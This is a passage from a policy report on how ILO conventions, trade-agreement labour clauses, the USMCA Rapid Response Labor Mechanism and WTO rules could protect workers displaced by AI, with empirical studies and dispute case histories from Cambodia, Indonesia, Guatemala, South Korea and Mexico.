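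Ma's more encouraging result does not carry over so easily, because the Committee on Freedom of Association hears only complaints about union rights. It could take up a case in which an employer used automation as a pretext to remove union members, but not one in which the employer only gave too little notice. A union complaining about notice would have to make a representation to the Governing Body, which it can do only if its country has ratified the relevant convention. The ILO could open a similar complaints procedure on dismissal to unions in every member state, but governments that have refused to ratify Convention 158 would probably oppose it.

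Trade agreements and company codes offer little help here either, because they borrow mainly from the core conventions, none of which deals with severance or unemployment benefit. The best example of a court enforcing Convention 158 is still the 2008 French ruling against a two-year period without protection from unfair dismissal. The ruling fits Menashe's account, because a national court applied an ILO standard. But France had ratified the convention, and workers in India or the Philippines could not rely on it in the same way.

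Researchers could test Convention 158 more directly by applying Ma's method to the University of Cambridge's scores for dismissal law, which cover many of the countries that have ratified it. They would need to check whether protection rose after ratification and whether it fell less in later recessions, because the convention would have to prevent cuts if AI put pressure on governments. Convention 168, on unemployment benefit, has too few ratifications for a reliable statistical test, so we would learn more from the histories of individual countries.

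## Studies of trade-linked labour standards

Unlike the ILO, importing countries can grant or withdraw market access according to how exporters treat their workers. Cross-country studies find that tying access to labour standards improves labour law more often than it improves working conditions. Studies of individual factories find clearer gains for workers, although some small employers closed.

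### Following the customer's standards

Greenhill and colleagues tested whether importing countries' labour standards spread to exporters through trade. California's strict limits on car exhaust had spread this way, because manufacturers elsewhere needed the state's buyers. Labour standards might not, because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust at the border but cannot tell from a shirt whether the people who sewed it could join a union.

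For each of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, one study averaged the collective labour rights scores of the countries that bought its exports, giving bigger customers more weight. In 2002, Egypt's customers, led by the United States, Italy and Britain, averaged 23.1 for labour law on a scale that runs to 28.5, while Egypt scored 12.5. When the customers' average was 1 point higher, the exporter's own law score was about 0.3 points higher three years later. If a country moved a fifth of its exports from customers that score 15 to customers that score 25, its customers' average would rise by 2 points and, on this estimate, its own score would rise by about 0.6.

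For labour practices, the effect was less than half as large. It appeared only after three years, and it disappeared when the researchers allowed for worldwide changes from year to year.

Buyers with high standards may simply prefer suppliers that already treat workers well. To check this, Greenhill and colleagues replaced actual exports with the exports they would expect from countries' size, distance and shared language, and the results barely changed. More seriously, the finding depends largely on differences between countries. When they compared each country only with itself over time, they reported a significant effect only when they left out income and population. Trade could also weaken protection, since an exporter that sells more to countries with weak labour rights might let its own decline.

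### What labour clauses change

Of the 351 trade agreements signed between 1995 and 2021, 29 per cent contain a labour clause. About three-quarters of those clauses are binding, meaning that they include a procedure for settling disputes. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso counted how many labour topics each agreement covers, from child labour to penalties, and gave each developing country a score for its most demanding commitments. A country whose score for binding commitments was one standard deviation higher had a labour law score 0.59 points higher, against an average of 8.9. Labour practices, which average 4.6 on the same scale, did not detectably improve. Clauses without a dispute procedure changed neither labour laws nor labour practices.

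A simple comparison does not show the improvement in labour law. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso think this is because rich countries demand the strictest clauses from partners with weak labour rights, which hides the benefit. They therefore predicted each country's clauses from the agreements its partners had signed with others. If Peru's partners put labour clauses in most of their agreements, Peru will probably have one too, whatever its own record on labour rights. The prediction works fairly well, but the results would be misleading if partners that insist on labour clauses also influence labour law in other ways, such as through aid.

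Kamata's *Labor Clauses in Regional Trade Agreements and Effects on Labor Conditions* (2016) examined workers' actual conditions rather than scoring their rights. Kamata read 223 agreements and counted only those that both called for international labour standards and set out procedures for cooperation and for consultation or disputes. Kamata then measured how much of each country's manufacturing trade these agreements covered. In 136 countries from 1995 to 2011, wider coverage brought no clear improvement in manufacturing workers' earnings, hours or fatal injuries within four years. Countries did not ratify more of the ILO's core conventions either. The data are poor, with some countries reporting injury rates above 100 per cent, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

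Kamata (2014), in *Regional Trade Agreements with Labor Clauses*, used a looser definition of a labour clause and found higher earnings in middle-income countries, along with less trade. The earnings gain is hard to trust because it disappears under the stricter definition, when one would expect stricter clauses to raise earnings more.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement between studies. According to Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's review of earlier research, a 2012 study by Kim found that America's trading partners improved labour rights before their agreements took effect, when the United States could still refuse to sign. Postnikov and Bastiaens found that the European Union's partners improved theirs afterwards. A study that measures changes only from the day an agreement takes effect will miss any improvements a country made to secure it.

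Money for enforcement may matter as much as the threat of a penalty. The same review describes research by Dewan and Ronconi on 25 Latin American countries. Those that signed a trade agreement with the United States employed more labour inspectors and carried out more inspections, because their labour agencies had larger budgets. In *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements*, Bazillier and Rana (2025) found that legally enforceable clauses led countries to ratify more ILO conventions but did not reduce violations. Agreements that set up institutions for cooperation improved both law and practice, although an earlier study of cooperation clauses found gains only in law.

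World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* compares countries whose agreements contain labour, environmental or civil rights provisions with countries that signed similar agreements without them. It finds that most indicators did not improve. It also warns that if donors trust dispute procedures to secure compliance, they may give less aid to the areas those procedures cover. A labour ministry could then have less money to meet stricter obligations.

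Only two of the studies in Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's review cover severance or unemployment benefits, the protections that people who lose jobs to AI would need most. Häberli, Jansen and Monteiro examined notice periods, severance and benefit levels in 74 countries from 1980 to 2005. After trade agreements of all kinds, these protections weakened in high-income countries, strengthened in middle-income ones and did not clearly change in poor ones. Martinez-Zarzoso and Kruse studied 96 countries and found that agreements with labour clauses brought partners' severance pay and unemployment benefits closer together, while agreements without them tended to widen the differences. But the clauses did not raise the level of either protection. Convergence alone is not evidence that workers gained, because it can also happen when the more generous country cuts back.

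### Bans on child labour

A labour clause can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements*, Abman, Lundberg and colleagues (2023) used household surveys from 101 developing countries to compare agreements with and without a commitment to abolish child labour. They followed each country from three years before an agreement took effect to three years after.

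Under trade agreements without a child-labour ban, the share of 14- to 17-year-olds in work fell by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points from an average of about 15 per cent, though the smaller estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding a ban raised the share by 0.9 to 1.3 points, enough to cancel most or all of the fall. It also lowered enrolment by up to 1.2 points in primary schools and 0.9 points in secondary schools.

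Abman and colleagues' explanation is that governments may enforce such a ban by fining employers who hire children under 14. Employers who still hire them would then pay them less to make up for the risk. A family that relied on a 12-year-old's wages would have to replace the lost income, so a 15-year-old would leave school to work. The younger child might even work longer hours. The researchers could not test this directly because they had no data on how each government enforced its ban. Their estimates for children under 14 are also too imprecise to confirm the explanation or rule it out, perhaps because parents conceal illegal work.

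Abman and colleagues suggest paying families to keep children in school, a policy that reduced child labour in Mexico. Doepke and Zilibotti argue in *International Labor Standards and the Political Economy of Child Labor Regulation* that boycotts and standards imposed from abroad can weaken support within a developing country for its own ban on child labour.

The child-labour result does not apply to all labour standards, because a ban on child labour, unlike a right to join a union, takes away income a poor family may depend on. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank that favours free markets, nevertheless cites the result in arguing against strict labour standards in trade agreements generally.

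### Better Factories Cambodia

The best-known attempt to reward good conditions began in 1999, when the United States still limited how many garments each country could sell there. Cambodia earned about 80 per cent of its export income from textiles and clothing, so a larger quota was worth a great deal to it. The arrangement worked like this:

1. The United States offered to enlarge Cambodia's quota if the country enforced its own labour law in garment factories.
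2. ILO monitors inspected the factories.
3. If conditions had improved, the United States granted extra quota.
4. Factories could then sell more to American buyers, which helped to pay for the improvements.

The reward went to the country, but each factory paid for its own improvements. Suppose there are 200 equal factories, that obeying the law costs each one $10,000 a year, and that full compliance earns extra quota worth $4 million, or $20,000 per factory. If all comply, each factory gains $10,000. But if one factory cheats and the extra quota shrinks by a two-hundredth, all 200 factories share the $20,000 loss, so the one that cheated saves $10,000 and loses only $100. Governments can face the same prisoner's dilemma over labour protection.

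Public reporting made it riskier to cheat. From 2001 to 2006 the inspection programme, now called Better Factories Cambodia, published its findings with factories' names, so a clothing brand could see which ones broke the law and buy elsewhere. The two incentives ended at different times:

| Period | Extra quota for good conditions | Reports that name factories |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Yes | Yes |
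| 2005–2006 | No | Yes |
| 2007–2013 | No | No |
| From 2014 | No | Yes |

The quotas ended because the worldwide textile quota system ended, not because of anything Cambodia did, and compliance did not collapse. Ang, Brown and colleagues found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* that factories also kept improving after named reports stopped, but more slowly. Even factories without a reputation-conscious buyer did not fall back to their original level of compliance. Better Work, which grew out of the Cambodian programme, cites an estimate that public reporting had lowered the probability of a violation by an average of 4.7 per cent. According to Robertson's *Lights On* (2020), compliance improved again when named reports returned.

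The evidence for public reporting is fairly good, since compliance responded both when reporting stopped and when it resumed. There is less evidence for the quota, the better-known part of the scheme, because it covered the whole industry at once and left no similar Cambodian factories for comparison. The slower progress after 2006 could also have other causes, since the easiest improvements come first and the financial crisis soon cut orders from American shops.

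Stanford Law School's *Monitoring in the Dark* describes how the programme came to resemble ordinary factory auditing after the quotas ended. It accuses the programme of secrecy about its inspections and of protecting factory owners and foreign buyers instead of responding to workers who asked for help.

Complying with labour law does not seem to have driven Cambodian factories out of business. Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2013), in *Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards?*, found that factories with better compliance were more likely to survive. They tested whether buyer type or access to credit explained this link and concluded that neither did. Good managers might still be better at both complying and staying in business, so the result is stronger evidence that compliance did little harm than that it helped.

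### Indonesian wages under American pressure

The United States can also use trade preferences to press for better working conditions. Greenhill and colleagues report that it carried out about 100 labour reviews of 42 countries between 1984 and 2000 and suspended preferences for 13 of them. In Indonesia, US government pressure contributed to steep rises in the minimum wage during the 1990s, while activists campaigned against sweatshops that made clothes and shoes for foreign brands.

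Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2004) could study the effects of the minimum wage and the campaigns separately because the minimum wage applied throughout manufacturing, while the campaigns concentrated on particular industries and regions. In *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, they compare wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms that activists had targeted with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. They report that the campaigns and the minimum wage together raised unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants by 50 per cent.

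The minimum wage rises and the campaigns affected employment differently. *Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) found that the wage rises reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns had no significant effect on total employment in textiles, footwear and clothing. More of the targeted plants closed, but the surviving plants hired enough people to offset the job losses. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), the final version of the research, adds that investment and profits fell and that smaller plants became more likely to close.

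Owners paid for part of the wage increase, and some unskilled workers lost jobs or were never hired because of the higher minimum wage. The clothing and footwear exporters could keep hiring partly because demand for their products was growing. A similar wage rise in a shrinking industry would probably eliminate more jobs.

### Do labour clauses protect jobs in rich countries?

Many developing countries object that rich countries use labour clauses to protect their own industries. A poor country's main advantage in trade may be cheap labour. If a clause makes that labour more expensive, the country loses orders, and factories in the rich country keep business they would otherwise have lost. In the 1990s this argument kept labour standards out of the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed in Singapore in 1996 to leave the subject to the ILO. Rich countries then pursued it through smaller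 agreements. Bellakhal, Ben Kheder and Haffoudhi (2025) report in *Labor Clauses in Preferential Trade Agreements* that 9 per cent of new agreements in the 1990s had a substantial labour clause, compared with 52 per cent between 2010 and 2017.

There is good reason to suspect protectionist motives behind labour clauses. Bellakhal and colleagues cite two studies that found evidence of protectionism, and Greenhill and colleagues note that unions trying to keep out cheap imports can share an interest with human rights campaigners. Developing countries also seldom ask each other for labour clauses. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso found them in only 12.5 per cent of agreements among developing countries, compared with 39 per cent of agreements between rich and developing ones.

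Labour clauses adopted for protectionist reasons do not necessarily restrict trade. If they worked like hidden tariffs, they should reduce exports from poor countries to rich ones. *Labor Clauses in Trade Agreements* (Carrère, Olarreaga and Raess, 2022) tested this with data on trade between pairs of countries. Abman and colleagues report that the study found no significant effect on trade on average, while Bellakhal and colleagues report that it found a general increase in exports from developing to developed countries. These summaries can both be right, because the average also includes trade between other kinds of partners.

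Exports could rise because some customers prefer goods from factories that treat workers well. Bellakhal and colleagues cite research by Distelhorst and Locke showing that retailers bought more from suppliers after those suppliers met labour standards. But the effect came from the clothing industry, which activists had targeted for years. A maker of unbranded machine parts has less reason to expect more orders for meeting the standards. Kamata's 2014 finding of reduced trade in middle-income countries is also evidence against a rise in exports, though it has the same weaknesses as the finding on earnings.

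If labour clauses made legal employment too expensive, as the protectionism objection holds, more firms should also operate informally, outside labour and tax law. Bellakhal and colleagues tested this with data from 112 countries for 2000 to 2017. Trade agreements with rich countries enlarged the informal economy in poorer ones, but by less if they contained a labour clause. Where the clause came with extensive cooperation, the informal economy shrank, contrary to what the objection predicts.

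On balance, the objection is more convincing about rich countries' motives for wanting labour clauses than about the clauses' effect on exports. National totals can still hide losses, for example if large exporters gained orders while small factories like those in Indonesia closed. South-East Asian governments are still considering the question. ASEAN's *Regional Study on the Implications of the Inclusion of Labour Provisions* (2026) appeared in August with support from Australia, one of the region's richer trading partners.

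The form of the incentive also matters. Cambodia could earn extra access to the American market, so it would have kept its basic quota even if it had failed an inspection. A country that depends on an existing trade preference can lose current sales, and its workers may lose their jobs. To answer the charge of protectionism, rich countries could offer more rewards like Cambodia's, although their own garment workers would then face more competition.

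### Applying this to office work and AI

Customer-service calls have no quota that could be enlarged as a reward, so the part of Cambodia's scheme that call centres could copy is its public reporting. A bank could require its contractors in Manila to accept inspections and publish the results, including whether they gave dismissed staff the notice and severance the law requires. But the bank's influence depends on its remaining a customer, so it would lose that influence if it replaced the contractors with software.

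Higher labour standards could hasten the decision to replace a contractor's staff with software if they make the staff more expensive than the software. In Indonesia, growing demand for clothes and shoes helped exporters keep hiring despite higher wages. Exporters of routine office work may not have that help if AI reduces demand for their services.

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's scores cover minimum wages, safety and working hours but, like the older index of collective labour rights, leave out severance and unemployment benefit.

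Many of the office workers most exposed to AI live in the importing countries, where researchers have studied the effects of labour clauses much less. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso left high-income countries out of their main analysis because they expected little effect where standards were already high. The average effect on labour law was smaller when they included these countries. However, the clauses bind both sides, and some include a promise not to weaken existing labour law, which could deter a rich country from making dismissal easier.

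Raising labour standards abroad can protect an American clerk from cheaper foreign labour but not from software. A trade agreement could help by committing the American government itself to minimum notice periods or unemployment benefits, though the little research on those protections has found no evidence that labour clauses have raised them.

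## Records of labour disputes under trade agreements

The strength of a labour clause depends on its complaint procedure, and governments have seldom used these procedures. The United States lost its case against Guatemala even though it proved that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law. The European Union won a case against South Korea under an agreement without penalties, and South Korea ratified three ILO conventions soon afterwards. In Mexico, the United States can penalise individual factories, and it had opened at least 50 cases by October 2026.

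### Guatemala: 74 workers and no breach

In April 2008 American and Guatemalan unions asked the US government to act against Guatemala under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. A ruling came nine years later. The International Labor Rights Forum, a campaign group, attributes part of the delay to an enforcement plan that the two governments signed in 2013 and Guatemala did not fully carry out.

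The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's ruling *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) deals largely with workers dismissed during attempts to organise or bargain. Guatemalan courts ordered employers to reinstate and compensate them, but the government did not enforce the orders. The panel found such failures at eight worksites, involving 74 workers.

Under CAFTA-DR, a failure to enforce labour law is a breach only if it is part of a "sustained or recurring" course of conduct and occurs "in a manner affecting trade". The United States argued that any failure that lowers a trading company's labour costs affects trade. Guatemala argued that prices or trade flows must change. The panel settled on a test between the two: the failure must give an employer engaged in trade "some competitive advantage". The results at four of the employers show how demanding this was:

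| Employer | What the United States proved | Effect on trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Avandia (garments) | The company dismissed all nine leaders of a new union. Nine months after the court order, seven were still out of work there. | Yes |
| Fribo (garments) | The company dismissed 15 workers. They returned about three months after the court order, but seven never got their back pay. | Not proven |
| Alianza (garments) | The company dismissed one worker. The evidence on 32 others was too thin. | Not proven |
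| Solesa (rubber) | Two workers did not get their jobs back. | Not proven, and nor was it proven that Solesa exported to a member country |

The United States argued that a company that sacks organisers without penalty will face weaker unions and pay lower wages. The panel agreed that this can happen, but usually wanted evidence from the workplace, such as an organiser's account of how the dismissals had affected the union. The United States supplied no such evidence. Even so, the panel inferred the effect at Avandia, because the company had removed the union's entire leadership just as the union was trying to start bargaining.

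The failure at Avandia affected trade, but a single failure is not a recurring course of conduct. The eight failures together might have been such a course, but the United States had not shown that together they affected trade. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017) quotes the panel as saying that one part of the test was missing "whichever way they are viewed". Guatemala had therefore not breached the agreement.

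The complaint might have succeeded with better evidence, since the panel explained what would have persuaded it. But its procedures made such evidence hard to test, because it could not question witnesses at a hearing or require either government to hand over documents. The trade condition also leaves out many workers. Under the agreement, a government can let a company ignore court orders indefinitely if the company neither exports to other member countries nor competes with imports from them.

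### South Korea: a ruling without penalties

The European Union's trade agreement with South Korea, in force since 2011, contains labour commitments but no fines or tariffs for breaking them. In July 2019 the EU asked for a panel of experts to examine two complaints, which the legal article *And So It Begins* sets out. The EU complained that South Korea's union law violated freedom of association and that the country had not made "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify four of the ILO's fundamental conventions.

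South Korea replied that the EU had to show a connection with trade. The panel disagreed, because the two sides had promised to respect ILO principles in general, not only in exporting industries. The United States had lost its case against Guatemala because it did not prove such a connection.

*The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, reports that in January 2021 the panel found that South Korean law fell short on freedom of association and recommended changes. The panel rejected only the complaint about ratification, accepting that South Korea had made enough effort, although the German campaign group PowerShift describes it as having rejected the case.

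South Korea ratified three of the four conventions in April 2021, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *EU-Korea DAG follows the developments in South Korea*. The three cover forced labour, freedom of association and collective bargaining. Another legal article, *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*, attributes both the ratifications and changes in South Korea's union law to the dispute.

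The ruling cannot explain all of this. South Korea's parliament had amended the union law at the end of 2020, before the panel reported, and the government complained that the panel had not considered the amendments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Expert Panel*. South Korean unions had also campaigned for ratification for decades, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Decades-long campaign by unions leads to ratification of core ILO conventions* (2021) describes. The open case probably helped the unions more than the final ruling did. Similarly, some of America's trading partners improved labour rights while waiting for their trade agreements to be signed.

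PowerShift argues that a ruling without consequences puts no pressure on South Korea, which is hard to accept in full given the country's ratifications. But South Korea is a rich democracy with strong unions, and its government already wanted to ratify. A government that expected to gain investment by keeping unions weak could have ignored the same ruling.

### How a complaint against one factory works

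The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced an older trade agreement in 2020, includes a procedure called the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. It covers only the rights to organise and bargain collectively. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) and ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a running record kept by an association for trade compliance staff, describe the steps:

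1. Anyone can send a petition to a committee led by the US Labor Department and the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR).
2. The committee has 30 days to decide whether the mechanism covers the workplace and whether the evidence is credible.
3. If so, the United States asks Mexico to investigate. It can also suspend the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, which leaves importers unsure what they will owe.
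4. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish its review.
5. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a remedy.
6. If they disagree, the United States can ask for a panel of labour experts, who may visit the site.
7. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose other penalties. After repeated violations, it can keep the factory's products out altogether.

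A case at the Akwel factory in Ciudad Juárez went through most of these steps. A union petitioned in October 2024, and the United States requested a review on 22 November. Mexico reported a violation 45 days later, on 6 January 2025. Under the agreed remedy, the company took back three workers with back pay, paid severance to six, reorganised its personnel management and trained all its staff on neutrality towards unions. The United States closed the case in September 2026 and told customs to resume settling duties. The review was quick, but the whole case took 23 months. It never reached a panel, and the factory kept its tariff benefits.

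Under the USMCA, a factory that breaks the law risks its own sales. This fixes a weakness in Cambodia's quota scheme, where every exporter shared the loss when one factory broke the law. The United States also does not have to prove a competitive advantage, as it did in the Guatemala case. It has to show only that the workplace trades with the United States or competes with American companies in one of the agreement's priority sectors.

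### What Mexican workers have gained

The best-known success came early, at the General Motors plant in Silao, which had 6,500 employees. Many Mexican unions had long signed contracts that suited employers without consulting the workers. The mechanism helped Silao's workers get a fair vote on their contract in August 2021, and a union election followed in February 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases*. Their new independent union won an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

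The threat of losing American sales has little effect, however, on an employer that is ready to leave. Two petitions helped workers at VU Manufacturas, a car parts factory, to organise, but the company, which had been close to bankruptcy before the first petition, shut the factory instead of bargaining.

By mid-2025 the United States had asked for 38 reviews, which had led to 26 resolutions and more than $6 million in back pay and benefits, according to a USTR report. USTR counts nearly 45,000 workers who benefited directly, an average of about $130 each, so most of them must have gained something other than money, such as a fair union election. The payments were concentrated among people who had lost their jobs. USTR (2024) reports that at least 154 dismissed workers at one plant each received severance and back pay worth at least nine months' wages. The back pay alone came to more than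 $600,000.

These totals do not show how many people got their jobs back. *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025), by the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for a stronger mechanism, counts cases instead. The United States received 56 petitions in the first five years and opened 37 cases. Of the 32 that had ended by mid-2025, nearly two-thirds led to reinstatements. But most cases opened since 2023 have not produced a new union or contract. Half of all concluded cases ended during Mexico's review, and a case that ends at that stage may not count as a first offence if the company violates workers' rights again.

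Brookings finds a new union, or a new or revised contract, in 11 of the 32 cases. Eight contracts in the car industry, covering 21,348 workers, raised pay by an average of 8.5 per cent when inflation was 5.5 per cent. But fewer than one in a hundred of Mexico's more than 5 million manufacturing workers has benefited directly. Others may have gained because employers feared a complaint. For example, an independent union organised a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí without a complaint. However, Brookings finds no effect on wages across the economy.

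### A call centre in Hidalgo

The case most relevant to the jobs that AI threatens concerns Atento, a call-centre company in the Mexican state of Hidalgo. In late 2023 the telephone workers' union complained that Atento was dismissing the union's organisers and pushing staff towards a rival union. Mexico agreed that Atento had violated workers' rights but thought the company had since remedied the violations. The United States disagreed that it had remedied them and asked for a dispute panel in April 2024.

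The panel visited the call centre in May 2025 and ruled against Atento that August. According to USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights by Atento* (2025), the panel found that the company had discriminated against the union's entire leadership and created "a climate of fear". USTR called this the first successful labour case under any trade agreement's dispute procedure, overlooking the EU's case against South Korea.

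The panel first had to decide whether the mechanism covered Atento's call centre. In its request for a panel, USTR had argued that American companies buy services from Mexican call centres, but this one worked for the Mexican bank BBVA México, according to Courthouse News. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Lessons from the First U.S. Win in a Trade and Labor Dispute* (2025) explains that the panel did not consider the call centre's services "actually traded" between the two countries. The panel accepted the case because Atento's services compete with American ones and belong to a priority sector.

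That reading brings many service workers under the mechanism but leaves the United States little to penalise. The agreement allows penalties on services, but a tariff cannot apply to a phone call between a Mexican bank and its customer, and a charge on American buyers would raise nothing if no American buys the service. USTR did not announce a penalty with the ruling. Without one, the result depends on whether Mexico is willing to act and how much Atento cares about its reputation.

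Service workers can still win if the two governments agree. In early 2026, a trucking company that carries Hyundai products from Mexico to the United States reinstated drivers it had dismissed for union activity and gave them back pay, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rethink Trade Celebrates USMCA Labor Rights Enforcement Win for Cross-Border Truck Drivers*. However, that company's service does cross the border, and its work depends on a customer that does a lot of business in the United States.

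Only two other cases had produced a panel ruling by October 2026. The United States lost the first, over the San Martín mine, when the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction (Kagan, 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). In March 2026 another panel found a severe violation at the Camino Rojo mine.

### The 2026 review and the funding cuts

The mechanism's future is uncertain because the United States declined on 1 July 2026 to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The agreement stays in force with its labour rules unchanged, but the three governments must review it every year, and it will expire in 2036 unless they all agree to extend it.

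Labour was added to the agenda of talks between the United States and Mexico in July. Another round was planned for September, but no date had been announced by mid-October. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told senators that labour was among the subjects likely to need more work in 2027, and his office is taking public comments on the next review until 12 January. Unions and campaigners want the mechanism to cover more sectors and to apply equally to American workplaces. At present, a complaint can be brought against an American workplace only if the workplace is already under an enforced order from the US labour relations board, and every case so far has concerned Mexico.

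Brookings reports that the Trump administration has cut funding to organisations that support the mechanism's work, such as the Solidarity Center, and that Mexico's labour institutions also lost enforcement funding in 2025. The United States still opened at least 12 cases between mid-2025 and October 2026, about the same rate as before. Congress had already given USTR $30 million for this work, which may be one reason. The cuts could still do damage that doesn't show up in the number of cases, because workers need help to gather evidence and new unions need help to negotiate their first contracts.

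Protecting American jobs is an open motive for some of the recent cases. When USTR acted against Yokohama's tyre factory in Coahuila in September 2026, it pointed to the closure of the company's plant in Virginia and the loss of nearly 600 jobs there. The Mexican workers' complaint may be entirely justified, but workers whose factory does not compete with an American one may find it harder to get the United States to take up their complaints.

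### Why the World Trade Organization has no labour clause

A labour clause at the World Trade Organization (WTO) would bind far more countries than any regional agreement. At their 1996 meeting in Singapore, WTO members left the subject to the International Labour Organization (ILO). They also renewed their commitment to core labour standards, rejected using those standards for protectionism and agreed that the competitive advantage of low-wage countries must not be called into question.

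Labour standards came up again in Seattle in 1999, when President Clinton suggested that trade sanctions might one day back them. Developing countries objected strongly, and this and other disputes led to the collapse of the conference. Ministers reaffirmed the Singapore position at Doha in 2001. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can keep a labour clause out. As a result, no member can complain to the WTO that another has cut severance pay or stopped enforcing its labour law.

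WTO rules still affect how governments respond to AI displacement. Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, argues that governments will turn to tariffs, import restrictions and subsidies to protect workers from AI, and that existing rules forbid many of these measures or leave their legality unclear. The main obstacles and Chen's proposals are:

| What a government might try | The obstacle | Chen's proposal |
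|---|---|---|
| Require people, not software, to answer customers' calls | A foreign AI supplier could claim that the rule discriminates against a "like" service | Members agree that AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them are not alike |
| Put a tariff on imported AI services | Members have repeatedly renewed a 1998 ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions | Reconsider the ban |
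| Limit a sudden surge of AI imports | Emergency limits exist for goods but not services, and require more than job losses | Create an AI safeguard for goods and services that job losses alone can trigger |
| Subsidise manufacturers that keep and retrain staff | Other members can challenge subsidies aimed at particular goods industries, while no WTO rules limit subsidies for services, including AI | Protect such subsidies, and restrict those that speed up job-replacing automation in services as well as goods |

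Chen's first obstacle comes from a dispute over online gambling, in which a WTO panel decided that when the United States opened a service sector to foreign suppliers, it opened that sector to every means of delivery, including the internet. By the same reasoning, a country that opened its market to foreign translators or call centres years ago may also have opened it to foreign AI. A government that restricts chatbots to save call-centre jobs has practically admitted that the two services compete, which is the main test the WTO uses to decide whether services are "like".

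The emergency rules for goods also fit AI badly, because they apply to one product at a time and require serious injury to the industry that makes it. Employment is only one sign of injury, alongside sales, output and profits. An industry that adopts AI, doubles its profits and halves its workforce may therefore not count as injured.

Chen identifies gaps, but the proposed distinction between kinds of AI would be hard to apply. The same chatbot can suggest answers to a support agent one month and replace the agent the next. Chen concedes that governments may be unable to separate the two kinds in some cases. Governments might do better to regulate how employers use the software than to classify it at the border.

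The proposed safeguard could also hurt workers in poorer countries. One of Chen's examples is a surge of AI-enabled outsourcing that replaces a country's own service providers. The United States could use such a safeguard to keep out a Philippine call centre whose staff had become more productive with AI, but not to stop an American bank from replacing its clerks with American software, because the bank would have imported nothing. Chen's reforms would give governments more freedom to protect their own workers but would not stop any government from weakening labour protection.

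*AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes something closer to a labour clause. The WTO would tie commitments on digital trade to assessments of their effects on workers, and employers would assess AI systems before using them to hire, manage or dismiss people. Governments that have refused a labour clause since 1996 would probably resist the WTO measure, but individual countries could require the employers' assessments without the WTO.

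### Could a complaint be about AI displacement?

None of these disputes involved workers replaced by AI, so any answer has to be inferred from the treaties and rulings. Suppose the company with 300 support staff is in Mexico and serves American customers. If it replaces all 300 with software and pays them what Mexican law requires, it has not denied anyone the right to organise or bargain. The American committee would have to reject the workers' petition, because displacement alone breaks no rule that the mechanism enforces.

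The result could be different if the company used automation to get rid of a union. If it dismissed the union's leaders, said that software had replaced them and kept other people in the same jobs, the case would resemble Atento's. A petition might also succeed if the company refused to bargain over the change when Mexican law required it to. Proving that the company had automated a whole department to escape a union would be much harder, because the company could point to the money it saved.

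The gap is larger for unpaid severance, which the rapid response mechanism doesn't cover. The United States would instead have to complain that Mexico was failing to enforce its labour law generally. But the USMCA and CAFTA-DR both define labour law for this purpose by a list of subjects, including union rights, forced labour, child labour, minimum wages, hours and safety. Neither list mentions severance or unemployment benefit. Yet unpaid severance would meet the Guatemalan panel's trade test more easily than most violations. If the company owed each of the 300 workers $4,000 and paid nothing, it would gain $1.2 million, and a panel could calculate that without an organiser's testimony.

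The EU's agreement with South Korea comes closer to prohibiting a race to the bottom, since each side promises not to weaken labour protection in order to encourage trade or investment. The complaining side would still have to prove that this was the motive. India and Argentina gave domestic reasons for their recent reforms, and most governments could do the same. Even a successful complaint would lead only to recommendations, as the EU's first one did.

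If the United States won a case about the 300 support staff, it could try to charge American companies for using the call centre. That might work while the companies still needed its staff, but once software in the United States answered their calls, there would be no Mexican service left to penalise. India and the Philippines, which do far more of this work, have no comparable agreement with the United States.

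Future agreements could add notice and severance to the labour laws that governments must enforce. Penalties would be most useful if they fell on the employer that owed the money, wherever its software ran, because that employer may still have assets after a call centre closes.

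## Programmes that share the cost across borders

Conventions and labour clauses set out what governments and employers owe workers, but they don't provide the money for it. The European Union has shared some of the cost of job losses through a small fund that makes grants after mass layoffs and a much larger lending programme that kept people in their jobs during the pandemic. The global minimum tax on company profits instead protects the revenue that each government needs to support its own workers.

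### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The EU set up the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2007 for people who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. It pays for retraining, job-search help and business start-ups, on top of what national employment services offer, but not for unemployment benefit. Allowances can make up at most 35 per cent of the package, and workers receive them only while they take part.

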